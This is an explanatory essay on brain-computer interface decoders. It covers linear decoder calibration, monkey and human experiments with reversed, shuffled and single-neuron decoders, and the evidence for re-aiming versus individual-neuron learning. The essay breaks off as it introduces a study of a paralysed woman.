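# Learning arbitrary brain-computer interface decoders, and what successful readout fails to show

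## How a brain-computer interface decoder works and what it assumes

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and uses it to control a device, such as a computer cursor, a robotic arm or a wheelchair. Researchers develop these systems mainly for people with paralysis, and neuroscientists also use them to study how the brain learns. A formula called a decoder converts the recorded activity into the device's movement. Designers normally base the decoder on an assumption about what the activity represents, such as the user's intention to move right.

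That assumption is less necessary than one would expect. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) shuffled a decoder's weights among the neurons, so that its output no longer tracked the monkey's arm. After a few days of practice, the monkey completed 94% of trials correctly. If a decoder with scrambled weights can work well, it is unclear what one can infer from good control about the neural activity behind it.

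### Spikes, firing rates and preferred directions

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. A fine electrode in the cortex picks up spikes from the cells nearest its tip. Software counts the spikes in short, successive time windows and divides each count by the window's length to get the firing rate. In *Less is more*, Alcolea, Ma and colleagues (2025) recorded from a monkey with a 128-channel electrode array in the motor cortex, the part of the brain most directly involved in producing movement. They filtered the voltage on each channel, registered a spike whenever it crossed a threshold of 5.5 times its root-mean-square value, and counted the crossings every 50 milliseconds.

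In *Learning to Control a Brain–Machine Interface for Reaching and Grasping by Primates*, Carmena, Lebedev and colleagues measured firing rates from 0.1 to 40 spikes per second, with a mean of 8. At that mean rate, a 50-millisecond window contains 0.4 spikes on average. One neuron in one window therefore carries very little information, so decoders combine many neurons and often several windows.

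The idea that such counts might reveal a direction comes from experiments on monkeys that were simply moving their arms. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements and Cell Discharge*, recorded single cells while monkeys moved a handle in eight directions. Of the 323 cells that were active in the task, 241 fired most for movements in one direction and gradually less as the movement turned away from it. A plot of a neuron's firing rate against the direction of movement is its tuning curve, and the direction at the peak is its preferred direction. For about three-quarters of the tuned cells a cosine fitted the curve well:

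f(θ) = b + m cos(θ − θₚ)

Here f is the firing rate, θ is the direction of movement, θₚ is the preferred direction, b is the average rate over all directions, and m is the increase above b at the preferred direction. One cell in the paper had b = 32.4 and m = 22.6 spikes per second and a preferred direction of 161° (roughly leftward). It fired at about 55 spikes per second for movements in that direction and about 10 for movements in the opposite direction.

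A rate of 32 from this cell fits a movement toward 71° and a movement toward 251° equally well, since both lie 90° from the peak. Neurons with other preferred directions resolve the ambiguity. In *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets in Three-Dimensional Space*, Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988) described how a population of 475 tuned cells could uniquely determine the direction of a reach.

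In the 1982 paper, Georgopoulos and colleagues left open whether the cells followed the direction of the monkey's force or the direction of its movement, which partly coincided in the task. A neuron's "preferred direction" therefore describes its tuning, not necessarily its function. The review *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* cites similar tuning in monkeys that resist a push without moving the limb, and changes in tuning when the arm's posture changes. Some researchers therefore regard preferred directions as a by-product of muscle control. A decoder can use the tuning whether or not they are right, which suggests that a signal's usefulness does not establish what it represents.

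### The centre-out task

Most experiments on decoder learning use a version of the centre-out task from 1982. A monkey holds a handle over a light at the centre of a flat surface. One of eight lights, spaced 45° apart on a surrounding circle, comes on, and the monkey gets a drink for moving the handle to it. The task is useful because it samples directions around the whole circle from the same starting point.

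Ganguly and Carmena ran the task in two modes. Under manual control, the monkey moved the cursor with its arm, which sat in a robotic frame. Under brain control, the experimenters took the arm out of the frame and restrained it, and the decoder moved the cursor. The monkey had to bring the cursor to the centre, keep it there for about a quarter of a second, and then reach the lit target within 10 seconds. Success by chance was rare. With the monitor off and spontaneous activity driving the cursor, the monkey started a trial about once every two minutes and succeeded about once every ten minutes. When it was working, it started three to ten trials a minute.

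### Fitting a linear decoder

The simplest decoder in wide use is linear:

y = D r + c

The vector r lists the firing rates of the n recorded neurons in the current window. The vector y is the output, such as the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. D is a table of weights, also called the mapping, with one row for each output and one column for each neuron. Each weight is the amount its row's output changes when its column's neuron fires one more spike per second. The vector c holds constant offsets that correct for the neurons' baseline firing.

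Calibration means finding D and c from data. The experimenter records the rates r and a known movement y together for several minutes, then uses ordinary linear regression to find the D and c that minimize the sum of |y − (D r + c)|² over all windows. Ganguly and Carmena used ten minutes of real reaches, with shoulder and elbow angles as y. Their decoder used the last ten 100-millisecond windows, so each neuron had ten weights for each joint. Many other decoders add a term for the cursor's previous state, which smooths the motion. In *Brain–computer interfaces for dissecting cognitive processes underlying sensorimotor control*, Golub, Chase and colleagues (2016) write this general form as xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ, where x is the cursor's movement, u is the neural activity, and A and B are fixed parameters.

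A toy case with two neurons shows what the fit does. Suppose that when the user intends to move right, neuron 1 fires at 20 spikes per second and neuron 2 at 10, and that when the user intends to move left the rates are 10 and 20. Take the decoder

v = (r₁ − r₂)/10

where v is the horizontal velocity. Intending right gives (20 − 10)/10 = +1 and intending left gives (10 − 20)/10 = −1. In the general notation D is (0.1, −0.1) and c is zero. If both neurons fire at 15 when the user intends to stay put, the cursor stays put.

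The formula v = (r₁ − 15)/5 fits equally well, giving the same three answers while ignoring neuron 2. Real recordings have a milder form of this ambiguity, because when the activity of several neurons rises and falls together, a decoder can shift weight from one to another and predict almost the same movement. Ganguly and Carmena note that two decoders can predict arm movement equally well yet give particular neurons clearly different weights. A neuron's weight is therefore a poor guide to what the neuron does.

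Very different brain states can also produce the same output. Rates of 30 and 20 move the cursor exactly as rates of 20 and 10 do, because only the difference between them matters. The activity changes that don't affect the cursor make up what Golub and colleagues call the null space of the mapping.

When a monkey can reach, y is a measurement of its movement. A paralysed person makes no movement to measure, so something else has to take its place. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography and intracortical microelectrode arrays* (Hiremath, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes how the person usually watches, imagines or attempts a movement instead. *Advantages of closed-loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces for people with tetraplegia* (Jarosiewicz, Masse and colleagues) says that the user typically imagines steering a cursor that is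 moving by itself. Watching alone can be enough. In *Intracortical brain-computer interface for navigation in virtual reality in macaque monkeys*, Saussus, De Schrijver and colleagues (2026) calibrated the decoder on about seven minutes in which monkeys passively watched a sphere travel to its targets. They then kept the decoder fixed, whereas other systems continue refitting it during use. Three monkeys reached average success rates of 64%, 73% and 83% in a centre-out task where chance was 20 to 23%.

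In all these procedures, the experimenter supplies y and assumes it is what the user had in mind. One common decoder, ReFIT, does this explicitly. As Alcolea and colleagues explain, its calibration replaces the cursor's actual direction with the direction the user is presumed to have wanted, which is always straight at the target, and sets the speed to zero once the cursor is inside it. This presumption is sensible, but it means that the decoder's content comes from labels the designers wrote.

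### Prediction, control and assumed content

When people say a decoder "works," they may mean that it predicts movement from recorded data, that a user can control a device with it, or that the neural activity represents what the designers say it does. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to test. The experimenter sets aside some recorded data, runs the decoder on it, and compares the output with the actual movement. *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* (Astrand, Wardak and Ben Hamed, 2014) states the usual inference that if decoding beats chance, the population contains reliable information about the variable. That is fair, but a population can contain information about many variables. Carmena and colleagues ran several linear models in parallel on the same recorded population. In well-trained monkeys, the models accounted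 for up to 85% of the variance in hand position, 80% in hand velocity, 95% in gripping force and 61% in the electrical activity of arm muscles. Single neurons contributed to all of these predictions. These results could support calling the population a position signal or a force signal, and the regression gives no basis for choosing between the two.

Control is different because the user is part of the system. In an open loop, activity drives the output and the user gets no feedback. In a closed loop, the user sees the cursor move, compares it with the target, and changes the activity accordingly. The decoder converts the new activity into cursor movement a fraction of a second later, and the cycle repeats. The user does not need to know the decoder's weights, or even that it has any. A visible error and some way of changing the activity are enough to start.

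The toy decoder shows how a user can compensate for a decoding error. Suppose the rates vary smoothly with intention, so that an intended velocity u produces r₁ = 15 + 5u and r₂ = 15 − 5u. The decoder (r₁ − r₂)/10 then returns exactly u. If a calibration error adds an offset of 0.5, the decoder is off by 0.5 in every window of recorded data. In use, the cursor slides to the right when the user wants it still. The user sees this and tries to move it left. At u = −0.5, the rates are 12.5 and 17.5 and the output is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the cursor stops even though the decoder still has the offset.

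Koyama, Chase and colleagues (2010) compared nine decoders in *Comparison of brain-computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control*. Some decoders assume that preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, which is often false. In the 1982 sample, for example, 50 of the 241 tuned cells preferred 45° and only 15 preferred 225°. This assumption was one of the two that most affected accuracy in offline reconstruction. In online control, users compensated for the directional bias it caused, and how the decoders smoothed the cursor's path became the largest remaining factor.

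How well a decoder predicts recorded movements can therefore be a poor guide to how well a person can control it. Alcolea and colleagues tested 48 people on a simulated interface, in which a glove tracked the fingers and a neural network trained on monkey recordings turned finger positions into artificial firing rates. How accurately each decoder reproduced the calibration movements was almost uncorrelated with how many targets the person later hit (correlation −0.03). The firing rates were synthetic and the users had healthy hands, so this result may not apply to implants. But *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, a study with three participants in a clinical trial of implanted interfaces, addresses the same problem, that decoders tuned offline sometimes fall short in use because calibration leaves out the interaction between decoder and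 user. This can happen with practised users too. When Ganguly and Carmena replaced a decoder that their monkeys had mastered with one newly fitted to arm movements, performance dropped, and it recovered quickly when they restored the old one.

How readily users adapt in the short run is less certain. Saussus and colleagues replayed recorded activity through the same decoder offline and got lower success rates than the monkeys had achieved live. They attributed most of this gap to timing differences between the live system and the replay, rather than to adaptation. Their more direct evidence is mixed. In the two initial tasks, performance rose within 37% of sessions, fell within 20% and stayed level in the rest. In the harder tasks, declines were more common than improvements.

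Calibration on real movements initially gives the claim about content some support, because the weights reflect a relation observed during calibration. That relation may not hold after the switch to brain control. Carmena and colleagues used ordinary decoders, fitted to monkeys' own movements, and compared the tuning of the same neurons before and after the monkeys stopped moving their arms. The two patterns correlated at only 0.48. Tuning became shallower in 68% of the neurons and deeper in 18%. Hiremath and colleagues accordingly treat natural and arbitrary mappings as two ends of a continuum, with some learning required even near the natural end.

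In the toy example, the user who cancels the drift keeps the cursor still, as they want. A designer who reads the output as the user's intended velocity would record an intention of zero, even though the user's neural activity is that of someone pushing left at half speed. Golub and colleagues rightly count it as an advantage of these systems that the experimenter knows the complete mapping from neurons to cursor. But that mapping starts at the firing rates and doesn't include what the user did to produce them.

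## Monkeys and people who learned arbitrary decoders

A calibrated decoder starts from some natural relation between neural activity and movement, whereas experimenters set an arbitrary decoder's weights without regard to what the neurons normally do. If a user can control an arbitrary decoder anyway, the designers' assumption about what the neural activity represents cannot explain that control.

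The simplest way to make an arbitrary decoder is to assign the output freely. The experimenter picks a neuron and decides that a high firing rate will raise a cursor or release food, and the subject has to learn how to produce that result. Arduin, Frégnac and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional control of a one-dimensional robotic actuator by operant conditioning*, used this method with rats, which moved a water bottle to their mouths by changing one neuron's firing rate. The paper contrasts this method with decoding the subject's intention. The review *Decoding Local Field Potentials for Neural Interfaces* calls free assignment the "biofeedback" approach and notes that it needs no labelled calibration data.

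Experimenters can also deliberately break a decoder's calibration. A reversed decoder has the sign of its weights flipped, so activity that moved the cursor right moves it left instead. A shuffled decoder keeps the same weights but assigns them to different neurons.

Reversal and shuffling can pose very different problems. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down. Each fires at 15 spikes per second at rest, at 20 when the user intends its preferred direction, and at 10 when the user intends the opposite one. The calibrated decoder is

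x = (r_right − r_left)/10, y = (r_up − r_down)/10

If the experimenter reverses it, the user can simply intend left to go right. Now suppose that the experimenter instead exchanges the weights of the "right" and "up" neurons:

x = (r_up − r_left)/10, y = (r_right − r_down)/10

Intending right gives x = (15 − 10)/10 = 0.5 and y = (20 − 15)/10 = 0.5, so the cursor moves to the upper right. Intending up gives the same result, and intending left or down moves the cursor to the lower left. No intended direction moves it to the lower right, because that would require the "up" and "down" neurons to both fire more, and one normally fires less when the other fires more. A shuffle among dozens of neurons with varied tuning is unlikely to make different intended directions produce identical movements like this, but the example shows why success with a reversed decoder doesn't guarantee success with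 a shuffled one.

### Rewarding a single neuron

In the earliest experiments, researchers freely chose which neuron would control a reward. In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity*, Fetz (1969) gave monkeys a food pellet when a single neuron in the precentral cortex, which contains the motor cortex, fired at a high rate. Usually the monkeys could also hear or see a signal that tracked the neuron's firing rate. After several training sessions, they could raise the rates of newly isolated neurons by 50 to 500%. This is operant conditioning, in which reward makes a behaviour more frequent, but the rewarded behaviour was a neuron's firing instead of a lever press.

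A monkey might raise one neuron's firing rate by becoming excited, which could raise the rates of many neurons at once. A fairer test requires the monkey to control one neuron separately from another. *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning* describes early work in which monkeys raised one neuron's rate while lowering a second neuron's on the same electrode. Lecture slides from the University of Washington credit Fetz and Baker (1973) with showing independent control of neighbouring neurons. But Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*, point out that this independence was incomplete, because the trained neuron and its neighbour were highly correlated in about half of the pairs that Fetz and Baker recorded.

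In *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), two monkeys took part in 38 experiments, each with one neuron whose firing earned a reward and one in the opposite hemisphere whose firing did not. Both neurons changed their firing when the task began. As the monkey gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other showed no further significant change. The experimenters also reversed the rule for the same monkey and pair of neurons, so that the previously unrewarded neuron earned the reward.

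Movement is another possible explanation, since neurons in the motor cortex often fire when the animal moves. Fetz and Finocchio (1971), in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, tested this in one monkey with its arm in a cast. They recorded a neuron and four arm muscles, gave each signal a weight, and delivered juice when the running sum crossed a threshold. This was in effect a small linear decoder with weights set by hand. One neuron fired along with the biceps when the monkey bent its elbow, when it tensed the muscle in a locked cast, and when it earned juice for the neuron's bursts alone. The experimenters then gave the muscles negative weights, so any contraction counted against the reward. After about 15 minutes, the monkey was producing the neuron's bursts with no measurable muscle activity. With five other neurons, it suppressed 80 to 100% of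 the muscle activity with little or no loss in the neuron's bursts.

The monkey was less successful at the opposite combination, tensing the biceps while keeping the neuron quiet. Biceps activity rose by 300%, but the neuron's activity fell by only 10%, perhaps because the monkey had already been working for seven hours.

Fetz and Finocchio concluded that even a consistent correlation between a neuron's activity and a muscle's is not enough evidence that one causes the other. They added that breaking the correlation does not disprove a functional relation, but only shows that the relation is flexible. A neuron that can burst on demand while the biceps is slack may still help drive the biceps when the monkey bends its elbow.

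### Moving a paralysed wrist with arbitrary neurons

In *Direct control of paralyzed muscles by cortical neurons*, Moritz, Perlmutter and Fetz (2008) artificially connected single neurons to muscles in two monkeys. They used every neuron they could isolate well in the hand and wrist area of the motor cortex, including those with no evident relation to the wrist.

The monkey first matched targets by twisting its wrist against a sensor, which let the experimenters measure the neuron's tuning. Next, the neuron's firing rate moved a cursor directly for ten minutes. The experimenters then numbed the nerves to the wrist muscles with a local anaesthetic and used the neuron's rate to control electrical stimulation of the paralysed muscles. The cursor now followed the force at the wrist. To reach an outer target the monkey had to raise the neuron's rate until the muscle contracted, and to reach the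 centre it had to let the rate fall. For one neuron the rule was

current = 0.4 × (rate − 16)

with the current in milliamperes and the rate in spikes per second. There was no current below 16 spikes per second, and the current could not exceed 10 milliamperes. A rate of 26 therefore gave 4 milliamperes, and any rate from 41 upward gave the maximum.

The monkeys succeeded with 44 of 45 neurons. They hit 4.0 targets per minute in the first two minutes of practice and 14.1 in their best two minutes, in sessions that averaged 66 minutes. Errors fell from 20.7% of targets to 0.8%. Comparing the best two minutes with the first two overstates the learning, because some of the difference is luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a threefold gain. The anaesthetic was also effective, since with the stimulator off the monkeys could produce on average no more than 18% of the force they had used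 to hit the targets.

One of the monkeys also learned a reversed rule, in which the current rose as the neuron's firing rate fell. With 11 neurons on this rule, the monkey hit 13.4 targets per minute at its peak and made no errors, which was about as good as its performance on the ordinary rule.

The neurons' normal tuning helped mainly at the start. Its strength accounted for 33% of the variation in how well the monkeys first controlled the cursor, but only 3% of the variation in their peak control of the stimulator. Practice is the obvious explanation for the difference, although the two figures also come from different tasks. A monkey using one untuned neuron reached 18.5 targets per minute. Only 9 of the 38 neurons in the comparison were tuned, so a small lasting advantage from tuning would have been hard to detect.

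A larger sample did show a small advantage for tuned neurons. In Moritz and Fetz (2011), *Volitional control of single cortical neurons in a brain–machine interface*, monkeys used 246 neurons, one at a time, to move a cursor to targets that required high or low firing rates. They gained control of all of them after an average of 28 minutes of practice per neuron. For tuned neurons, the cursor moved along the neuron's preferred direction. For the 164 untuned neurons, the experimenters chose arbitrarily whether a high rate moved it left or right. The monkeys hit 15.8 targets per minute with tuned neurons and 12.0 with untuned ones, and Moritz and Fetz suggest that the match with preferred direction explains the difference.

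They also checked whether the monkeys were simply raising activity across the cortex. In 55 cases they had recorded a second neuron at the same time, and its firing rate was nearly uncorrelated with the controlling neuron's (average correlation 0.04). Practice did not seem to give the neurons a new role in movement. Of 199 neurons tested before and after cursor control, about the same number were tuned to wrist force each time.

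These are large numbers of neurons from very few animals. The two monkeys in the 2011 paper have the same labels, species, ages and weights as those in the 2008 paper, so they are probably the same animals. One of them supplied 39 of the 44 neurons that controlled the stimulator. The results are good evidence that a monkey can learn to control most neurons an electrode happens to record from, but weaker evidence about how much monkeys differ in this ability.

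### Single neurons in people

People can also control single neurons outside the motor cortex. Patel and colleagues worked with 11 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Most of the trained neurons were in the hippocampus or the amygdala, regions involved in memory and emotion. The experimenters chose each neuron for its recording quality and a baseline firing rate above 0.5 spikes per second, regardless of what it responded to.

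The neuron's rate set the height of a red square on a screen. Participants had to lift the square above a line and hold it there for half a second, without being told how. In earlier human studies, as Patel and colleagues note, control had relied on imagined movements or on concepts that the experimenters already knew the neurons responded to. *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons*, for example, reports that people could regulate such neurons to influence the competition between an image on the screen and one in their mind. The participants with the red square had to find a meaningful strategy, whereas people in that position have one from the start.

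Each trial continued until the participant succeeded, so a random burst of firing would eventually complete it, and the success rate therefore does not measure learning. Patel and colleagues counted a session as successful learning if the neuron's average or peak rate rose significantly from trial to trial. Of the 17 sessions, 10 met this standard, and they came from 7 of the 11 people. If the rates had only varied at random from trial to trial, one would expect fewer than one session to meet it. However, a slow drift in firing could also produce a rising trend.

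The activity of neighbouring neurons makes general arousal or drift a less likely explanation. Only 15 of 116 changed their firing significantly around the moment of success. The trained neuron became less correlated with its neighbours in sessions with learning and more correlated with them in the other sessions. One participant learned to control one neuron in the right hippocampus but failed with another in the same region. Sessions typically lasted under an hour, so some failures might have become successes with more practice.

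These single-neuron tasks all have a one-dimensional output, so a subject can succeed through anything that raises or lowers the neuron's firing rate, whether a memory, a mood or an effort to move. Such shortcuts are less likely to work when a decoder reads many neurons and moves a cursor in two dimensions.

### The same decoder for 19 days

Until 2009, most experiments with population decoders refitted the decoder every day and recorded from a changing set of neurons. Ganguly and Carmena argued that this forced monkeys to relearn the task each time. They fitted a decoder to arm movements on the first day, then kept both the decoder and the set of neurons fixed for up to 19 days. They could record from 75 to 100 neurons on a given day but used only those whose spike shapes and firing statistics stayed constant, which left 15 in Monkey P and 10 in Monkey R.

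Both monkeys improved from day to day. Monkey P's performance levelled off after day 8, and by then the monkey was accurate within the first five minutes of a session. The cursor's path to each target wandered at first but became more direct and repeatable, although it often remained curved.

Ganguly and Carmena also measured how each neuron's firing rate depended on the target during brain control, and called the pattern across all the neurons a map. The map changed while the monkey was learning and stabilized as its performance did. From day 9 to day 19, 14 of Monkey P's 15 neurons kept the same preferred direction. The map was already stable in the first 200 milliseconds of a movement, which is probably too early for the monkey to be correcting errors it had seen. So the monkey seems to have known in advance what activity the decoder required.

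Performance also depended on nearly all of the neurons. When the experimenters removed three at random from a decoder that a monkey had mastered, accuracy fell by more than half, and successful trials took 5.3 seconds instead of 2.5. Some of the loss may have come from an offset in the decoder's output, since removing a neuron also removes the steady contribution of its baseline firing.

Performance also dropped when the experimenters switched to a newly calibrated decoder. They gave the monkeys no warning of these changes and kept the blocks to about 20 minutes, which left little time to adapt. In a separate experiment, they refitted the decoder every day, and no stable map emerged.

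With more practice, one monkey learned to use a new decoder alongside an old one. Both came from ordinary calibration on arm movements. The new decoder differed significantly from the old one in 4 of its 15 weights for the elbow and 7 of 15 for the shoulder. The experimenters coloured the targets blue for one decoder and yellow for the other. By the fourth day, the monkey was completing 97.5% of trials correctly with one and 99% with the other, at almost the same speed.

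The neural activity behind these two performances differed. Nine of the 15 neurons changed their directional tuning when the decoder changed. The old decoder's map still closely resembled its earlier versions (a correlation of 0.86), while the new decoder's map correlated with them at only 0.3. The cursor took somewhat different paths under the two decoders, but significant differences in tuning remained after Ganguly and Carmena allowed for this. Both decoders had the same assumed content, the angles of the shoulder and elbow, and the monkey used the same neurons to reach the same targets with each, but the neurons' relation to those targets depended on the decoder.

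### The shuffled decoder

For the shuffled decoder, Ganguly and Carmena used a new set of 41 neurons in Monkey P. They kept each neuron's ten weights for a joint together and randomly assigned each group of ten to a neuron.

The monkey reached its 94% success rate by day 3 and held it through day 8. Over those days it took an average of 2.5 seconds to reach a target, close to its 2.3-second average over 19 days with the calibrated decoder. A stable map also emerged with this decoder.

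The monkey was apparently not using its arm to steer the cursor. In selected sessions, video and recordings from muscles near the shoulder showed no arm movement during brain control. Ganguly and Carmena also had the monkey make real reaches every day, and the neurons' tuning during those reaches stayed stable over the eight days. The same neurons could thus have one relation to the arm and, later the same day, a different one to the cursor.

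This is the most direct demonstration that a monkey can master a population decoder with scrambled weights, but it comes from one animal and one set of neurons. Other shuffles might have been harder, and later experiments found decoder changes that monkeys could not master within a day. The success rate also doesn't show how the monkey did it. Monkey P may have changed the firing of individual neurons to suit their new weights, or it may have found that the activity normally produced by intending some other movement happened to send the cursor where the monkey wanted.

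## Succeeding by intending something else

A user can master a changed decoder by intending a different movement, which researchers call re-aiming or intrinsic-variable learning. The user can also master it because particular neurons change how they respond, which is called individual-neuron learning. The cursor can move identically in both cases. But a decoder may be built on the assumption that the user intends to move right whenever the cursor moves right. Re-aiming makes that assumption false, while it could still be true after individual-neuron learning.

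### Two ways to solve a changed decoder

Let u be the movement the user intends, and let f(u) be the list of firing rates that this intention normally produces. The cursor's movement is then

y = D f(u) + c

If the experimenter replaces D with a different table of weights, D′, a user who keeps intending u gets the wrong movement. In re-aiming, f stays the same and the user finds another intention, u′, for which D′ f(u′) + c gives the desired movement. In individual-neuron learning, the user keeps intending u and f changes, because particular neurons change their firing independently of the rest.

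*Functional network reorganization during learning in a brain-computer interface paradigm* (Jarosiewicz, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes re-aiming as aiming at a virtual target. If a decoder turns every movement 30° clockwise, the user can aim 30° counterclockwise of the real target. "Intending" here means planning, imagining or attempting a bodily movement. A user who re-aims still wants the cursor to reach the real target.

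The two-neuron decoder from earlier shows what this does to the decoder's label. Its rates were r₁ = 15 + 5u and r₂ = 15 − 5u, and its output (r₁ − r₂)/10 equalled the intended velocity u. Reversing it gives

v′ = (r₂ − r₁)/10 = −u

A user who intends left at full speed (u = −1) produces rates of 10 and 20, and the cursor moves right at full speed. The user can control the cursor perfectly by always intending the opposite direction. But a designer who still labels a rightward output "intends right" is wrong every time. Anyone who knew the user's strategy could correct the label by flipping it, but no one could infer that strategy from the cursor's path.

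Individual-neuron learning could produce the same path. The user would intend to move right, and the neurons would have changed so that this intention produced rates of 10 and 20. The label would be correct. Since the two neurons fire identically in both cases, even a perfect recording of them cannot show which kind of learning took place.

Re-aiming can only use firing patterns that some intention already produces, while individual-neuron learning could in principle produce almost any pattern. Hwang, Bailey and Andersen (2013) point out in *Volitional Control of Neural Activity Relies on the Natural Motor Repertoire* that this difference matters for decoder design. Experiments by Moritz and colleagues had led to a proposal that simple arbitrary decoders might be more efficient than decoders that copy the natural relation between neural activity and movement. That would make sense if users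 could train each neuron separately, but much less sense if they are limited to the patterns they already have.

### The untrained-neuron test

Neurons that the decoder ignores can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the experimenter also records a third neuron with the same tuning as neuron 1. Before the reversal, it fires at 20 spikes per second when the cursor moves right. If the user then re-aims, it fires at 10 when the cursor moves right, because the user intends to move it left. If only the trained neurons have changed, it still fires at 20, because its firing has no effect on the reward.

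Hwang and colleagues ran this test on two monkeys in the parietal reach region, an area toward the back of the brain whose neurons mainly follow the location of a planned reach. Each session began with real reaches. A light came on for 0.3 seconds at one of two opposite locations, and after a delay of about 1.3 seconds the monkey reached to where it had been. The experimenters picked one neuron as the trained neuron and set a threshold between its average firing rates for the two locations, M₁ and M₂:

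threshold = (M₁ − M₂) / ln(M₁/M₂)

For averages of 20 and 10 spikes per second, the threshold is 14.4.

In the next block, the neuron's firing during the delay replaced the reach. If the firing rate fell on the usual side of the threshold for that light, the cursor appeared at the light's location and the monkey got juice. Otherwise the cursor appeared at the opposite location and the monkey got none. In the final block the experimenters reversed the rule, so the neuron had to fire more for the location that normally made it fire less.

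They measured each neuron's response to the reversal with a neural adaptation index:

NAI = ½ [1 − (a₁ − a₂)/(p₁ − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the neuron's average rates for the two locations under the ordinary rule, and a₁ and a₂ are its rates under the reversed rule. The index is 0 if the difference between the rates stays the same, 1 if it reverses exactly, and above 0.5 if the neuron now fires faster for the other location. For example, a neuron whose rates change from 20 and 10 to 12 and 18 has an index of ½ (1 + 6/10) = 0.8.

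Re-aiming predicts that untrained neurons will have indexes above 0.5 on successful trials and below 0.5 on failed ones. Individual-neuron learning predicts indexes near zero on both kinds of trial. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the second prediction makes the idealized assumption that each neuron changes independently. If changes in the trained neuron spread to its neighbours, untrained neurons could switch preference without any change of aim.

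The test also requires untrained neurons whose relation to the intended movement is already known. In the study by Patel and colleagues, most neighbours of the trained neuron did not change when participants succeeded, but the experimenters did not know what those neurons responded to. The result is not clear evidence of individual-neuron learning, because a memory or a mood could have driven the trained neuron while leaving most of its neighbours unaffected.

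### Monkeys that planned a different reach

Neither of Hwang and colleagues' monkeys had practised planning a reach away from a target. Monkey Y needed about ten days to learn the reversed rule with its first pair of locations. The experimenters used the same trained neuron from the second day to the tenth, and its index rose toward 1 with the monkey's success rate. Over 28 sessions with various neurons and locations, the monkey's peak success rate averaged 77%.

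On successful trials, 74 of the 124 untrained neurons switched their preferred location, and the median index was 0.70, compared with 0.38 for the same neurons on failed trials. This pattern fits re-aiming. The other 50 neurons did not switch, but noisy firing would hide some switches even if the monkey had changed its aim perfectly.

The monkey also transferred what it had learned to two of three new pairs of locations, exceeding 80% in the first session even though the neurons were different. Planning a reach to the opposite side works with any neuron, whereas learning to control individual neurons would have to start again each time. The third new pair again took gradual practice.

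The evidence from monkey G is weaker. Its success rate rose from near zero to about 50%, which suggests that it stopped planning reaches to the light. After 12 sessions and more than 5,000 trials, it still averaged 57%. On its successful trials, 22 of 32 untrained neurons switched, with a median index of 0.64. Hwang and colleagues conclude that this monkey was also trying to re-aim, but not very successfully.

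A monkey that planned its reaches at random could produce much the same result. Looking only at successful trials picks out those in which the trained neuron happened to fire in the reversed pattern, and neurons that normally vary with it would tend to show that pattern too. Monkey G's data therefore show that the neurons varied together, but not that the monkey had found a strategy. Random planning is less likely to explain the results from Monkey Y, which succeeded far more often than chance.

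Monkey G did better when the experimenters changed the feedback. The firing rule stayed reversed, but after a correct response the cursor now appeared opposite the light, where a re-aiming monkey would have been planning to reach. The monkey reached a stable, high success rate within six sessions. Since the trained neuron still had to fire the same way as before, this improvement is what one would expect if the monkey had been looking for the right aim.

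A simple reversal has an obvious solution, so Hwang and colleagues also gave Monkey Y a task with two trained neurons. One had to keep its usual preference between the two lights while the other had to reverse. For example, the lights might be on the right and left, with neuron A preferring the upper right and neuron B the lower right. Both normally fire more for the right light. The monkey could keep A's preference and reverse B's by planning a reach straight up for the right light and straight down for the left. If each neuron has cosine tuning with an average rate of 15 and a modulation of 5, planning up gives 18.5 for A and 11.5 for B, and planning down gives 11.5 for A and 18.5 for B. If both neurons had the same preferred direction, no planned reach would work.

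Monkey Y exceeded 80% in 9 of 14 sessions, each with a different set of neurons, and averaged 91% in those nine. Before each session it had made real reaches to eight targets, and in every session the experimenters found reaches among these that normally produced the patterns it was now using. In one session, the pattern for one light matched a reach to a target 45° counterclockwise of that light, and the pattern for the other matched a reach 135° counterclockwise.

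Activity in the untrained neurons weakly supported this explanation. When the trained neurons' activity matched one of these substitute targets, the untrained neurons' activity matched the same target in 30% of trials, compared with about 12.5% expected by chance with eight targets. Each session had only roughly four untrained neurons, which made it hard to identify one of eight targets from their activity. Even during ordinary reaches, the two groups' activity matched the same target in only 28% of trials.

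A change of aim should also affect neurons far from those the decoder reads. Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, rotated the cursor's movements by 30° for two monkeys. In some sessions the decoder read only neurons at the front of the brain, while the experimenters also recorded from the parietal reach region. The parietal activity shifted in the direction of the monkeys' corrected aim, not the cursor's visible error. This shift was only 14% as large as the shift in the decoder's neurons in one monkey and 37% as large in the other.

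Researchers disagree about how much of the learning in the motor cortex re-aiming explains. In *Behavioral and neural correlates of visuomotor adaptation observed through a brain-computer interface*, Chase, Kass and Schwartz (2012) attribute most of their monkeys' improvement to a change shared by all the neurons, while *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control* found re-aiming uncommon.

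### A woman who could say what she was doing

Monkeys cannot describe their strategies, and experimenters cannot tell them which part of the body to think about. A monkey might control a difficult decoder by thinking about wiggling its toes. The resulting activity could look like a new pattern when it was only one the experimenters had not seen before.

In *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex*, Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues (2019) avoided much of this problem by working with a 60-year-old woman with paralysis of all four limbs. Her electrodes were in the anterior intraparietal area, a region involved in grasping. The experimenters asked her to try to move only her right wrist. After each trial she reported the direction she had attempted as a position on a clock face, such as 12 o'clock for up.

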